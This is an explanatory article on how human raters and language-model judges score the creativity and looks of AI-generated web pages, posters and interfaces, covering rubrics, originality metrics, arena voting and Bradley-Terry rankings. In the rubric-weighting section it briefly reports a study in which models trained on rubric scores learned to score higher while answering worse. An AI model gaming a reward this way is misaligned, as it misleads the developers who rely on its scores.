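# Scoring the creativity and aesthetic quality of AI-generated designs with human raters and critique-writing language models

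## What is scored, and the two ways of scoring it

Generative AI models now produce web pages, advertisements, posters, illustrations and interface mock-ups. People who build, buy or rank these models need a way to tell good output from bad, and two are in common use. People can vote on the work or give it marks. Alternatively, a language model, usually one that reads images as well as text, can write a critique of the work and then score it or choose between alternatives. Below, a *design* is any artefact made by an AI model that someone wants scored, the *generator* is the model that made it, and a *model judge* is the language model that scores it.

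Suppose a pottery studio needs a landing page, the page that visitors reach first from an advert or a search result. The brief asks for a page that sells evening classes and takes bookings. Two generators each build one. Page A runs the term's dates along the curve of a large hand-drawn pot, in the browns and greens of the studio's glazes. Its booking button is pale grey on cream, and on a laptop the last line of the headline overlaps the pot's rim. Page B has a centred headline, a stock photograph of hands on a wheel, a row of boxes listing the courses and a big orange button. Everything lines up and every word is readable, but the same design could advertise yoga classes with a different photograph.

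A web designer sees the pages side by side, without the generators' names, and votes for page A, reasoning that the button would take ten minutes to fix and the idea is worth keeping. A model judge receives the same brief with the code and a screenshot of each page. It writes a critique that mentions the faint button and overlapping headline on page A and the clear hierarchy of page B, and it picks page B.

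The studio is imaginary, but published studies have used both procedures. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare anonymised landing pages from four generators, two at a time. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave model judges pairs of web pages built for the same request and compared the judges' choices with those of human experts.

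### Three qualities that come apart

The designer and the model judge may both be right, because they weighed different things. Aesthetic quality is how good a design looks to viewers. Structural quality is whether its parts fit and work together, as in the alignment and legibility of a page, the anatomy of a person in a picture, or the stability of a built structure. Creativity is originality combined with appropriateness to the task. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, describes some version of this two-part definition as by far the most common.

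Under that definition, a page of random coloured noise would not count as creative, because it would be an original answer to the studio's brief but no use to anyone. Page B suits the brief well but scores low on creativity because nothing in it is original. Page A scores high on creativity and, at least for this designer, on looks, but its structure is poor. Page B has excellent structure and passable looks. A single overall mark combines these qualities, and a reader who sees only that mark can't tell how they were weighted.

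In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare graphic designs from four image generators on nine criteria. They point out that a single preference vote could treat two layouts as equals even if one puts every element in the right place but gets the colours wrong, while the other follows the brief but gets the typographic hierarchy wrong. They also split typography into two criteria. One covered craft, such as font choice and spacing, and the other covered whether the words required by the brief were present and correctly spelled.

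Hopkins and colleagues found a similar split when designers rated advertising images at the final, polishing stage of a project. The generators Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image scored almost the same for following the prompt, 4.00 and 4.03 out of 5, but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. Only five designers worked on each type of design, so the exact size of that gap deserves little weight. Still, scoring only prompt-following would have missed a difference of nearly a full point.

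### Why there is no answer key

Evaluators can mark a maths problem against its solution and run a program against its tests. They can check a few aspects of a design in a similar way, such as whether the booking button opens a form. Most other aspects have no reference answer, since thousands of quite different pages would satisfy the pottery studio. Li and colleagues describe web development as open-ended for this reason. Hopkins and colleagues go further and argue that when professionals differ over mood or aesthetic direction, there is no correct answer that one of them has missed. For example, one of their reviewers found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

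An evaluator also can't use one good designer's choices as the answer key, because that key would count many other designers' choices as wrong. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers chose between pairs of interface screens, and two designers picked the same screen about 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Amabile's answer: ask experts separately

Psychologists who study creativity had this problem long before generative AI. Many used pencil-and-paper tests whose scoring rules were often based on the test author's intuition about what is creative. Teresa Amabile began developing an alternative in the late 1970s and described it in 1982 as the consensual assessment technique. She kept the usual conceptual definition of creativity as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. For measurement, she added a second definition, under which a product is creative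 to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

Under the procedure in *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011), judges must know the field well enough to have formed their own standards, but they need not be celebrated creators. Researchers don't train the judges, give them criteria or let them confer. The judges rate the works relative to one another, because student collages would all score near the bottom of a scale with Picasso at the top. Each judge sees the works in a different random order. When researchers try a new kind of task, the judges also rate technical execution and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something distinct from these qualities.

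These rules make agreement between judges informative. Coached judges may agree only because of the coaching, judges who talk may follow whoever spoke first, and a shared viewing order can push everyone's ratings the same way. Once the rules exclude these explanations, agreement most plausibly comes from the works themselves and the standards shared within the field. Those standards always affect the ratings. Hennessey and colleagues accept that every judgement of creativity belongs to a time and place, so a panel of web designers in 2026 measures what their profession finds creative at that time.

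It is less clear how much expertise the judges need. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the technique, reports that Amabile's 1982 studies used between three and 21 judges. In one of these studies, separate groups of judges rated children's collages. Reliability, on a coefficient with a maximum of 1 and a usual acceptable minimum of 0.70, was 0.88 among art teachers and 0.73 among psychologists. Other studies in the review found no advantage for experts, and the expertise needed seems to depend on the task.

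Graphic design was harder to judge reliably than collage. In pilot studies for *A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015), judges rated T-shirt graphics with a reliability of only 0.56 and typographic designs with 0.69. Jeffries suspected that some judges were rewarding polish and others ideas. In the main study, 16 professional designers were randomly assigned to one of two sets of instructions and rated 60 student works. Judges told simply to rate creativity had a reliability of 0.73 on typographic work and 0.75 on image work. Reliability was 0.82 and 0.80 among judges told to set aside technical execution and aesthetic appeal. With eight judges per group, these differences are modest, though they point the same way on both tasks.

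Jeffries deliberately chose works ranging from the weakest to the strongest for that study, because judges agree less when everything is about equally good. Four leading AI generators given the same brief may well produce four competent pages, in which case the technique's usual reliability figures probably overstate how much judges will agree.

### What a model judge receives and returns

Evaluators put quite different things in a model judge's prompt. Li and colleagues supplied the request, the source code of the two pages being compared, a list of criteria and, for models that can read images, a screenshot of each page. The criteria covered functionality, interface quality, code quality and interactivity, each with several items. The model scored both pages from 1 to 5 on every item, and the page with the higher total won. They also tried showing the model one page at a time and comparing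 the scores afterwards.

Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, used a much simpler setup. For AI-generated images, they gave the model one picture and a few sentences asking it to rate creativity from 1 to 5 and reply with only the number. In a second study, they had three of the models reason in writing before rating. Evaluators often want a written critique for its own sake too, because a developer can do more with a remark about a faint button than with a score of 3.

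Model judges appeal mostly because they save money and time. Cseh and Jeffries describe experts as scarce, busy and expensive. Zhu and colleagues paid ten designers about $90 an hour to compare four generators. Five worked about 13 hours each and five about 16, spread over a week, for a total of 145 hours and roughly $13,000. Adding a fifth generator would mean paying designers again. Orwig and Beaty, by contrast, used automated requests to have six models rate 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 sketches, producing nearly 15,000 ratings. A developer who repeatedly changes and rescores a generator would otherwise need a human panel at every step, which is the bottleneck Li and colleagues describe. Developers can also use a model judge's scores directly in training, which makes it important to know what those scores measure.

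### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same designs agree. Validity is whether the judgements measure the quality that the evaluator meant to measure. A script that always chose the page with more lines of code would be perfectly reliable but have no validity as a measure of creativity. The two are easy to confuse with model judges, because a model can easily repeat its judgements. Orwig and Beaty set the temperature of their models, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that the same picture would get the same rating every time, but this would make a bad rating just as repeatable as a good one.

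Amabile deliberately linked reliability and validity in her technique. Hennessey and colleagues write that reliability between judges is "by definition" equivalent to validity here, because a work is creative if suitable people independently agree that it is. That holds only if nothing irrelevant shifts the judges' ratings in the same direction, and their own article contains a counterexample. Undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. One group learned which artists were children, another received swapped labels, and a third received no labels. Reliability was high in all three groups, but both groups with labels, true or false, gave higher creativity ratings than the group without. Information from outside the collages had therefore affected the scores even though the judges within each group agreed well.

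Much of the evidence on both questions is reported as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from 1 (they move in perfect step) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises). It ignores the level of the scores, so if one judge always gives two points more than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

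Orwig and Beaty found that models they tested in March and April 2026 put AI-generated images in a broadly similar order to people but gave them higher creativity ratings on average. The models' ratings correlated with the human average at between 0.57 and 0.68. The human ratings averaged 2.39 out of 5, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. Someone could use the models' scores for a rough ranking, but using them to reject every image below 3 would keep many images that people had rated lower than that.

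Correlations also show when raters are substituting one quality for another. Hennessey and colleagues report that in studies of collages, ratings of technical goodness usually had no significant correlation with ratings of creativity. But Jeffries notes that some correlations between the two in Amabile's 1982 work were as high as 0.77. At that level, raters who call a design "creative" could largely mean that it is well made, and page B would score higher for creativity than it should.

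Studies with expert panels regularly report reliabilities around 0.8, while two designers in *DesignPref* often chose different screens. These findings differ partly because the panel figure describes the average of all the judges' ratings. Amabile originally calculated it as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* here is the mean correlation between two of them. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study in which ten expert poets rated poems with a reliability of 0.83. By this formula, two typical poets correlate at only about 0.33. On the same poems, 106 college students reached 0.94, but the figure drops to 0.53 for a panel of ten students.

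Agreement among model judges calls for the same suspicion. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three model judges compared 60 pairs of images for how strongly each showed a particular value orientation. This is a different question from beauty, but it poses the same measurement problem. Two model judges gave the same answer 74% of the time and two people only 54%, so the models were more reliable by that measure. When the human majority chose an image, the model majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 pairs. But the human majority called the images about the same in the other 30 pairs, while the model majority did so in only five of the 60. The models agreed with one another partly because they all tended to pick out differences where most people saw none.

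## Choosing which qualities to score

### One overall score or several

Before anyone judges the pottery studio's two pages, the evaluator has to decide whether to ask one question ("Which page is better?") or several. A single question takes little time to answer and lets raters consider whatever matters to them, including things the evaluator didn't think of, but the result doesn't show why a page won.

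A single score loses less information when the qualities it combines are strongly correlated, as they can be in text. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 language models on 67 creativity datasets in six areas, such as storytelling, humour and problem solving. One underlying factor explained 81.5% of the variance in the models' scores across those areas, so a single number per model loses fairly little. The paper reports no results for visual design, where the qualities seem to be less strongly correlated.

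*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored multi-screen app designs on 22 criteria. Eleven generators built the designs in Figma, a program that professionals use to draw interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same overall, at 85.7% and 86.7%, and Astra was slightly ahead on layout. But on whether the file was tidy enough for another designer to work in, Astra scored 69.9% and Opus 86.4%. That gap matters a lot to a client whose own designer will take over the file, but not to one who only wants pictures of the screens. In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Bin and colleagues, 2024), the result also depended on which quality was scored. Experts rated work that people made with AI help as more creative and unconventional than work made without it, but no more useful.

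Scoring separate criteria may also bring a model judge's preferences closer to people's. Huang and colleagues had three model judges score the same designs in three ways, then compared the results with votes by professional designers. With one overall score, the judges preferred the same design as the designers in 65.6% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 71.2% with six broad headings and to 76.6% with the 22 criteria, each with a description of what earns each mark. The last step added both more criteria and the descriptions, so it isn't clear which helped. The designers were also told to consider completeness, organisation, visual quality and usability, which are largely what the 22 criteria cover, so agreement might have been much lower if they had been told to vote for the boldest work.

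A list of criteria misses any quality that isn't on it, and can miss how the parts combine. Huang and colleagues point out that individually reasonable components can still form a confusing interface. A sensible default is to ask raters for an overall vote first, then ask about each criterion, and report both. If a page wins the vote but loses on every criterion, the list is probably missing something.

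### What can be checked and what rests on taste

Raters can settle some criteria by looking or measuring, such as whether any text overlaps a picture or whether the term dates match the brief. Other criteria depend on taste, such as whether the glaze colours set the right mood, whether a hand-drawn pot is a good direction for this studio, or whether running the dates along a curve was a risk worth taking. As Hopkins and colleagues argue, two people can disagree about taste without either being wrong. But if they disagree about whether a button works, one of them has made a mistake. Software or one careful person can therefore handle the checks, but matters of taste need several raters.

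*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores requirement checks separately from graded quality on 211 tasks, including slide decks and web pages. A design earns up to 50 points from yes-or-no checks, and ratings of its content, organisation, visuals and delivery then add or subtract up to 50 points. The nine generators differed little on the checks, averaging between 42.0 and 49.5 points, but their average rating adjustments ranged from 0.2 to 21.0. The ratings accounted for 73.4% of the gap between the best and worst generators. Even among designs that passed every check, the adjustment ranged from −5.55 to +25.00.

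Two of their examples suggest that taste makes up less than three quarters of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5's phone cards about hurricane forecasts passed every check, although much of the necessary text shrank to between 5 and 8 pixels on a phone. Kimi K3's animation of standing waves also passed, although dots that should have followed the curves drifted off them. Anyone can measure text size or see that a dot has left its curve, but nobody had written checks for these flaws, so they affected only the ratings. The ratings came from a single model judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the top-scoring generator. Ouyang and colleagues leave validation against human raters to future work.

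Many criteria mix facts and taste. A web-design prompt in *OpenSkillEval* (2026) has a single item covering a harmonious palette, readable fonts and consistent font sizes. A rater who finds the palette ugly but the text readable has to give a middling score, and nobody can tell the reason from that score. It's better to split the item into a check ("all body text is readable without zooming") and a rating of how well the palette suits the brief. *WebCraftBench* (2026) makes a similar split. It measures the percentage of requirements satisfied and scores looks from 0 to 5, with adjustments for seven aspects, including layout, typography and "emotion and trust".

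### Originality depends on the other designs

Raters have to judge a design's originality by comparing it with others they remember, though evaluators often list originality as one more matter of taste. In *WebCoderBench* (2026), for example, the top band of marks for a page's looks goes to a style that breaks with convention and could set a trend. Raters can't tell from the page alone whether its style breaks with convention.

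Raters can notice that a generator repeats itself only when they see several of its pages together. Suppose a generator uses the same idea for every small business. A bakery gets a big hand-drawn loaf with its opening hours along the crust, and a bicycle shop gets a wheel with prices around the rim. Someone who sees only one of these pages may well call it original, and so may someone who compares it with a rival's page, because each comparison includes only one page from each generator. Collecting more votes of this kind doesn't reveal the repetition. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, accordingly treats variety as a requirement on the model as a whole, separate from the creativity of any one response.

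In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in October 2026. They all work for Kombai, which develops AI products for interface design, so they have a commercial interest in how general-purpose models perform. They wrote 80 tasks, each in two versions that share a goal and screen type but differ in line of business and content. One of the 160 briefs asks for a mortgage application form with a named borrower and a given house price. The briefs leave layout and visual style open. Fifteen generators answered all the briefs, as did human designers, who adapted designs from public galleries.

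The benchmark rests on a similarity score, *S*, between two pages. Software divides each page into segments, such as navigation bars, tables and panels. Two image-reading models turn each segment into a list of numbers. A further trained step adjusts those numbers so that new wording, colours, icons or spacing make little difference, while deleting, reordering or regrouping elements makes more. An algorithm then pairs the segments of one page with their closest counterparts on the other, leaving a segment unpaired if nothing resembles it. Large segments near the top of the page count most. Colour enters separately at the end:

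*S* = 0.9 × layout similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity

The distance between the pages is 1 − *S*. A generator's originality is the average distance between its designs and those that generators from other companies made for the same brief. Its creative range is the average distance between its two designs for the two versions of a task. Appropriateness is the percentage of a brief's yes-or-no criteria that the generator's designs meet.

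| Measure | Average of the 15 generators | Lowest and highest generator | Human designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.547 (Kimi K3), 0.646 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.764, compared with generators |
| Creative range | 0.581 | 0.472 (GPT-6 Astra), 0.634 (GLM-5.3) | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness | 97.2% | 93.4% (MiniMax M3), 99.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 98.0% |

All fifteen generators met more than 90% of the criteria, but their designs resembled one another much more than they resembled the human ones. GPT-6 Astra's designs were the most different from those of other generators, but they also varied the least among themselves. People voting between generators might reward that difference, but their votes couldn't reveal the repetition. Even for two unrelated tasks, a single generator's designs were on average only 0.811 apart, closer together than the human designs for two versions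 of the same task.

### Does distance capture what people call original?

Rusia and colleagues compared their score with human judgement twice. In the first test, three reviewers looked at two pairs of designs at a time and picked the pair whose designs were more alike. The score matched the reviewers' pooled choice in 82.5% of the 80 cases where there was one, close to the 85.0% rate at which the reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers had used these cases to choose the scoring method, so they ran a fresh test in which reviewers labelled 100 pairs as either two distinct designs or a rehash. Given one pair of each kind, the score would place the distinct designs further apart about 85% of the time.

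This is decent evidence that the score measures repetition, but weaker evidence that it measures originality, because nobody asked the reviewers which designs were original. For example, Page A's most original feature is a drawing, and the trained step in the layout score discounts changes to graphics. If someone replaced the drawing with a stock photograph and kept the arrangement, a designer would say the idea was gone, but the score might barely change. The benchmark also consists of dashboards, forms, tables, settings pages and similar screens, where arrangement probably matters more than on a landing page.

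Distance also rises when a design is bad. Rusia and colleagues later added eighteen generators, twelve of which fell below 90% on appropriateness. The least appropriate, Seed 1.6 Flash, met only 73.7% of the criteria but scored 0.810 for originality, above the human figure of 0.764. A page that leaves out half of what the brief asked for will look unlike pages that include it, so originality scores mean little without appropriateness scores. The human designs scored well on both, so failure to follow the brief doesn't explain their distance from the generators.

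The human comparison has other limits. The 0.764 figure measures the distance between people's designs and generators' designs. The study doesn't measure how much two people's designs differ on the same brief, so the figure could have been high even if every designer had copied one template that no generator used. The creative range of 0.902 may be partly due to different designers making the two versions of a task, whereas each generator made both. All the generators also received plain prompts that didn't ask for anything unusual. The results support the fairly narrow claim that the default screens from these fifteen generators cluster together and change less with the brief than screens from a mixed group of designers. An evaluator who cares about that can use the measure, but "distinctiveness" would be a safer label for it.

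### Writing and weighting a rubric

To write a rubric, the evaluator takes a broad quality and asks what on the page would show that it was missing. "Easy to book" might become "the booking button is visible without scrolling". Each item should cover one fact, so that a "no" has only one meaning. For the mortgage brief in *Design Creativity Bench*, one item checks whether the purchase price appears as exactly $420,000. If the page shows a loan amount, which the brief doesn't require, another item checks whether it equals $336,000.

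A yes-or-no question works badly for mood or composition, because nearly every competent page would get a "yes". A scale with a written description of each level works better. Ouyang and colleagues use a scale from −3 to +3 on which 0 means ordinary work with no real defects. To earn +3, a design needs a non-obvious solution that clearly improves on an equally polished conventional one. They also adapt the descriptions to the audience and medium, because a text density that suits a projected slide may not work at all on a phone.

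Parts of a rubric can contradict each other. Under the guidelines in a web-page prompt from *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025), any noticeable flaw should lead to a low overall score, such as 10 to 30 out of 100. But in the worked example that follows, a page with slightly misaligned text and a misaligned image gets 75. A model judge that received both could justify almost any score for that page. Trying the rubric on a few real designs before using it would expose such a conflict.

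If all the points go into one sum, a design can make up for a fatal fault with minor strengths. Huang and colleagues guard against this with a pass-or-fail gate that gives a fundamentally broken design zero, whatever its other merits. Ouyang and colleagues group related checks and give credit only if every check in the group passes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar scheme for training language models, with groups of criteria that must all be met together.

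For the remaining points, the evaluator can ask several people who know the work which items are essential and check whether the weights match their answers. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use an old formula from test design. If *n* of *N* panel members call an item essential, the item scores (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), which runs from −1 to 1. Four out of five gives 0.6. They found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points to the items that the panel considered less essential. A language model played the experts on their panel, and the rubrics covered professional and computer tasks, so the rate in design could be quite different.

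Rubrics also tend to give more weight to qualities that are easy to check. Of the 53 points in the *FigmaEval* rubric, four are for sensible layer names and nesting, two are for overall visual polish, and none are for originality. The layer items are meant to ensure that other designers can edit the files, but a generator could score very well on this rubric with forgettable designs. The risk is greater if developers train models on the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained on medical and scientific rubrics, which mostly gave credit for including particular content, wrote answers that scored higher on the rubric but were worse overall.

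A developer at Anthropic weighted the qualities the other way in a system where one Claude agent makes web pages and another grades them on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the developer gave more weight to design quality and originality, and explicitly penalized stock components and familiar AI habits such as purple gradients over white cards. The developer reported that this led to bolder pages, but no panel of raters confirmed it. Telling the agents that "the best designs are museum quality" also pushed the pages towards one look. A rubric meant to discourage repetition can therefore cause it when the generator sees the rubric, and a grader that looks at one page at a time would have trouble noticing.

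### A rubric for the pottery studio

For the pottery studio, the gate could require that the page show the classes, dates and prices from the brief, and that its booking button open a working form. Pages that pass then get up to 100 points.

| Item | How to settle it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No text overlaps another element on a laptop or phone | Yes or no | 10 |
| The booking button has a contrast of at least 3:1 with its background | Yes or no | 10 |
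| The booking button is visible on a laptop without scrolling | Yes or no | 10 |
| Each date and price is the same wherever it appears | Yes or no | 10 |
| Mood | 0: clashes with an evening craft class; 1: suits one, but would suit many other businesses; 2: suits this studio in particular | 0, 10 or 20 |
| Composition | 0: the parts compete; 1: mostly holds together; 2: works as a whole | 0, 10 or 20 |
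| Idea | 0: a standard template; 1: a choice of its own that is mainly decoration; 2: an unusual choice that helps to sell or explain the classes | 0, 10 or 20 |

Page A fails on overlap and contrast, so it gets 20 of the 40 points for checks. A rater who likes it might give it 20 for mood, 10 for composition and 20 for its idea, for a total of 70. Page B gets all 40 points for checks, then 10 for mood, 20 for composition and nothing for its idea, which also comes to 70. With the same pages and ratings, page B would win by 80 to 63 if the checks carried 60% of the total instead of 40%, and page A would win by 77 to 60 if they carried 20%.

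The working form is again a gate, because if it were another 10-point check, a page that nobody could book through might still score 90.

The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results, then recompute the ranking with a few other reasonable weights. Ouyang and colleagues tried three alternative ways of combining their scores, and the order of the eight generators they compared stayed the same. In Rusia and colleagues' overall ranking, first place depended more on the weights. They gave originality nine-tenths of the weight and creative range one-tenth, arguing that a client mostly wants a page unlike those already in use, most of which come from other generators. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with these weights, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overtook it when creative range had a quarter of the weight. An agency that plans to order fifty sites from one generator would have good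 reason to prefer the heavier weight on creative range.

For the "idea" item, a rater judges only whether a page contains a visible choice that serves a purpose, which can be done from a single page. To test for repetition across pages, the evaluator could have each generator make landing pages for ten unrelated small businesses, print all ten on one sheet and ask raters how many distinct designs they see. The generator with the hand-drawn pot, loaf and wheel might get full marks for its idea on every page, even if all ten pages use the same idea.

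## Collecting human votes and turning them into a ranking

### Who votes, and on what question

The pottery studio could show its two pages to people who take evening classes, to professional designers, or to anyone who wants to vote. The prospective students know best whether a page makes them want to book. Designers notice careless spacing and know what a paying client would accept. Opening the vote to everyone can bring in hundreds of thousands of votes, enough to compare dozens of generators, but the evaluator has little idea who is voting.

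The largest public vote runs on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena's *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among its voters. Design Arena, a newer site for visual work, is also open to everyone. In an August 2025 *Launch HN* post, co-founder grace77 wrote that most users were developers who wanted an interface or designers who wanted variants faster. Few of them are likely to be the intended audience for a design that advertises, for example, a pottery class.

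For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) invited 194 people with professional experience, about 65% of them designers and 57% web developers, with some counted as both. The researchers worried that asking which page people liked more would invite personal taste, so they asked, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" That wording suits an agency, but a studio owner might do better to ask students which page they would book through.

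Expertise in one kind of design may not carry over to another. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers judged work only within their own disciplines, after three warm-up tasks. But four of the five discipline groups had just two designers, so one person's taste could strongly affect the group's results.

A ranking built from crowd votes needs some protection against careless voting. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) uses a simple check, mixing the real pairs with some in which one layout is deliberately empty. A rater who picks the empty layout is probably not paying attention.

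### Votes, ratings and ties

Jung and colleagues chose votes because people use rating scales differently. One designer's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, and a choice between two pages avoids this problem. However, there is little evidence that votes measure aesthetic quality more accurately than ratings do. In crowd experiments for the master's thesis *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) found that having people rate how much they liked an image from 1 to 10 worked as well as having them choose between two images, and that having them rank images worked worse. The samples were small, and all the images showed buildings.

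The choice between ratings and votes depends mainly on what the evaluator needs to know. A rating can show that both pages are poor, which a vote for the better page can't, but a vote can separate two good pages that would both be rated 4. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which compares browser games, lets voters answer "both bad" as well as "tie", but its ranking counts either answer as half a win for each side. A "both bad" vote on two broken games therefore affects the ranking in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones, so the share of "both bad" answers is worth reporting separately.

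Jung and colleagues allowed no ties. Forcing a choice captures slight preferences, but it records an arbitrary choice when the voter has no preference. Where ties are allowed, the way they are counted affects the win rate. If 40 of 100 voters prefer page A, 20 prefer page B and 40 call it a tie, page A's win rate is 67% with ties left out and 60% with each tie counted as half a win. Win rates from two leaderboards may therefore not be comparable if they treat ties differently.

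### What voters see

Voters can judge a screenshot quickly and all see the same thing, but they can't tell whether its buttons work. Jung and colleagues made voters open each full page in fullscreen before voting, so that they wouldn't choose a page for its attractive top section alone. Voters on Arena's web leaderboard use running applications. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* says their criteria include functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste. A high rating there may therefore reflect how well an application works as much as how it looks. Full-page screenshots are better for measuring aesthetic quality alone.

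Nearly all these systems hide the generators' names and put each design on the left or right at random. Jung and colleagues also cleaned the web addresses, which could have revealed which tool made a design. Arena shows the names immediately after each vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Random placement prevents any tendency to choose the left-hand design from favouring one generator, though the tendency still adds noise. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents, also estimates this position preference as part of its ranking.

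Voters don't always see the brief. Contra, a site where clients commission creative work, runs a vote called Creative Arena, and Contra's *Methodology* lists prompts among the things hidden from judges. Without the brief, judges can assess how a page looks but not whether it suits the client.

Including a human-made design gives the ranking a reference point. Without one, a page too poor for a professional to deliver could still rank first, so Jung and colleagues make no claim about parity with designers. *DesignTaste* (2026) compared six AI systems with award-winning human work on 100 poster tasks. On a 100-point scale, five of the systems averaged 2.4 to 5.8 points below the award winners, and the sixth, ArtArk, averaged 1.4 points above them. Award-winning work is a demanding standard, and a studio might learn more from a comparison with an ordinary page that a local designer made for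 a normal fee. Design Arena tried human entries in 2025, but more than a year ago grace77 reported that language models were still so bad at design that humans could beat them easily.

Design Arena doesn't ask voters for reasons. Another member of its team argued in the *Launch HN* thread that people can choose quickly but often can't explain why, and that the quality of feedback falls when a site asks for more than a choice. A reasonable compromise for developers who need comments they can act on is to store each vote first, then ask for a reason on a small random sample of votes.

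### How current systems run their votes

| System | Voters | Source of the briefs | Method of ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-Bench | 194 invited professionals | 30 briefs written by GPT-5 | TrueSkill, a relative of Elo |
| Design Arena | Anyone | Each user's own request | Bradley-Terry |
| Arena, web and images | Anyone | Each user's own request | Bradley-Terry |
| Creative Arena | Contra's users | Past paid projects | Elo, updated after every vote |

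Jung and colleagues collected 4,075 votes on websites that ten tools built in August 2025. They asked each expert for 60 votes but received 21 on average. Orchids came first, winning 67.5% of its comparisons, and Replit came last with 38.9%. Figma Make came second with 57.1%, although it worked from briefs shortened to fit its 500-character limit. The researchers describe Orchids as substantially ahead. The top two tools' rating intervals overlap a good deal (26.6 to 33.6 for Orchids and 24.1 to 30.8 for Figma Make), but each tool took part in about 815 comparisons, and a ten-point gap in win rate is unlikely to arise by chance with that many. Orchids' lead over the other tools is probably real, though it is weak evidence about the versions on sale now.

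Under Design Arena's *Methodology*, four generators answer the same request. The voter picks a winner from each of two pairs, then compares the two winners, then the two losers, and a tie-breaker completes the order, for five votes per session. The site leaves generators with fewer than 50 comparisons out of its main charts and typically calls results preliminary until 200. Contra also samples four generators at a time but schedules six comparisons.

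Arena collects votes on a much larger scale. Its web leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June (Arena, 2026). Its image leaderboard for art prompts, dated 29 November, had 953,510 votes on 88 models, with GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at 1,418 (Arena, 2026). A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join a leaderboard, according to the site's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

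### From votes to strengths

A plain win rate depends on the opponents. In a four-way bracket, for instance, designs that win their first comparison meet tougher opposition in the next. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each generator a positive strength *π* and assuming that its chance of winning equals its share of the two strengths combined:

P(A beats B) = *π*_A / (*π*_A + *π*_B)

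The odds that one generator beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a generator with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three votes out of four. This means odds multiply across comparisons. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A should beat C six to one, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This assumption lets a leaderboard rank 90 models without collecting votes on every pair.

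Ratios are awkward to read, so most people use logarithms. Let *a* = ln *π*_A and *b* = ln *π*_B. The formula becomes e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), and dividing top and bottom by e^*a* gives the usual form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. Elo ratings stretch the scale and move its zero. Huang and colleagues use *R* = *c* + 400*a* / ln 10, where *c* is any convenient constant. Substituting this into the formula gives:

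P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or 91%. A lead of 100 points means 64%.

To fit the model, software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the votes, taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero leads to a simple condition: each generator's actual wins must equal the wins that the model expects. If *W*_i is the number of wins for generator *i*, and *n*_ij is its number of comparisons with *j*, rearranging that condition gives an update rule:

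new *π*_i = *W*_i / Σ_j [*n*_ij / (*π*_i + *π*_j)]

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C are never compared. Every strength starts at 1. The first round of updates gives A, B and C strengths of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and the second gives 1.32, 0.99 and 0.72. With further rounds, the strengths approach the ratio 1.5 : 1 : 0.67, which means A should beat C 69% of the time. Design Arena uses an iterative fit of this kind and stops when the strengths change by less than 0.0001, or after 200 rounds.

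The fit fails if one generator wins every vote, because its estimated strength then grows without limit. DSArena and 3D GameDev Arena avoid this with regularisation, which pulls the strength estimates slightly towards the middle.

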